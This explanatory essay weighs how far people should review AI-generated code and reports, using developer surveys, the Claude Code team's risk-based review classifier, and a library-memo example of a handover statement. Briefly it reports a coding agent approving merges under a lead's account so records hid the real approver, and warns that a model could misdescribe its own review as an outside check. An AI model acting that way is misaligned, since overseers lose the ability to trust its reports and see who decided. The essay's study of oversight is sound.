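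A person's approval of AI-generated code can mean much less than a later reader assumes. In a survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% understand what a change is for without following every detail, and another 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

Most respondents (74%) said that a person always or usually checks what an AI review tool flags. This catches false alarms but not the defects the tool missed. Tracking the defects that reach users would give some idea of how many the tool misses, but only 22% said their organisations do this.

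General distrust doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers and found that 96% didn't fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it.

### Whether a person should read everything

There is a reasonable case against having a person read every line of AI work. People miss a lot too, and two human reviewers of the same scientific paper rarely raise the same problem. jbohnslav argues in *Code review in the age of agents* that AI tools inspect each line more carefully than any busy engineer will.

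Adding a person can make the result worse. Recchia and colleagues describe a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination typically did worse than the AI alone. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no average loss, and people were more useful when they were better at the task than the AI.

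Trusting AI too little also leads to mistakes. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's right answer only about half the time (51.0% for those without AI experience and 47.1% for those with it). A council that dismisses a sound memo because a model wrote it could end opening hours that residents value.

The Claude Code team makes the best-developed argument for having people read less code. Wang argues that asking whether a person read the code is a poor substitute for asking what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. The number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At that rate, reading each one for five minutes would take at least 2,500 hours a day. The team reports similar pressure in Claude Code's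 repository, which is separate.

The team therefore tries to give riskier changes more human attention. A classifier determines whether a change needs approval from zero, one or two people. According to paddo, changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the tests always need a person's approval, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without more reverts or incidents.

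Osmani, who later helped write the team's account, had already argued that the right amount of review depends on how much harm a failure would do, how long the code will be used and how many people need to understand it. By that reasoning, a bank's payment system needs much more review than a weekend project with a dozen users.

Critics reply that human review is for more than finding bugs. *The Greenfield Privilege*, an essay that predates the team's account, argues that calls to abolish review come from new projects where nobody is teaching anybody, or from companies selling a replacement. jbohnslav accepts that AI is better at inspecting code line by line, but wants someone on the team to have a mental model of the code, because the AI service will sometimes be down and people will sometimes have to fix bugs themselves. According to InfoQ's summary, the Claude Code team holds that nobody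 keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Wang does accept that review also has to spread understanding through a team.

One objection, from paddo, is that all the AI reviewers are Claude. The classifier could also label a dangerous change as safe, and then no person would read it. People also find it hard to sort changes by risk. In the LeadDev survey, 68% reported that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. In the library's case, replacing a door sensor would have looked like routine maintenance.

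Matching attention to risk still seems better than asking people to read everything, because they will skim most of it anyway. But somebody should check the risk labels, for example by closely reading a random sample of the changes that needed no human approval. If a sample of 300 turns up no serious defects, probably fewer than 1% of such changes have one that a careful reader could find. Organisations without the Claude Code team's tests and fast rollback have less room for error. Anthropic's own course *AI in the PR review loop* teaches teams adopting AI review to require approval from a person or group responsible for the code.

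### What to hand over with the result

Whoever receives the work needs to know where to focus. They can't learn this from a list of completed review rounds, but they can from a short handover statement of which claims had an outside check, which only a model reviewed, what the reviewers are known to miss, and what nobody examined.

Some evidence suggests that specific information helps. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. The statement should likewise name the check behind each claim so that the reader can repeat it.

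The record of a review should also name the person who decided to release the work. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial-technology startup where, for 71 of 263 merges, the only approval came from a coding agent using the technical lead's account. The platform recorded each one as an ordinary approval by the lead, so nobody could later tell from the records who had made the decision.

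The list of things nobody examined is the hardest part to write, because people can't list what they haven't thought of. It helps to trace each main claim back to its source. The memo's claim about the longer hours depends on a device that counted people, someone who recorded the counts, a calculation, a comparison with the whole country and an assumption about the cause. Any step that nobody checked goes on the list. The statement for the loop's version of the memo, before anyone had phoned the library's staff, might look like this.

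| Part of the statement | Entry for the Saturday hours memo, final version |
|---|---|
| Outside check | A clerk recalculated the 20% rise (1,840 to 2,208) from the June counts. The clerk also opened the source for the 2% national rise and found the sentence that supports it. |
| Model review only | The longer hours caused the other 18 points. Three reviewers raised no objection, but all three were copies of one model. |
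| Known misses | In a test, these reviewers passed 16 of 40 memos that contained a planted error. |
| Not examined | Nobody checked how the library counted visitors in either year, or compared the weekday counts. |
| Decision | The deputy librarian read this version in full and approved it for the council. |

The statement leaves out how many rounds of review there were and how many defects were fixed, because those numbers would make the memo look better without helping anyone judge it. The person who signs it should check the entries against the loop's records, because a model may have drafted them and could wrongly describe a review as an outside check. A council member who reads the fourth row can ask the staff how they counted visitors, and will hear about the new sensor before the vote.
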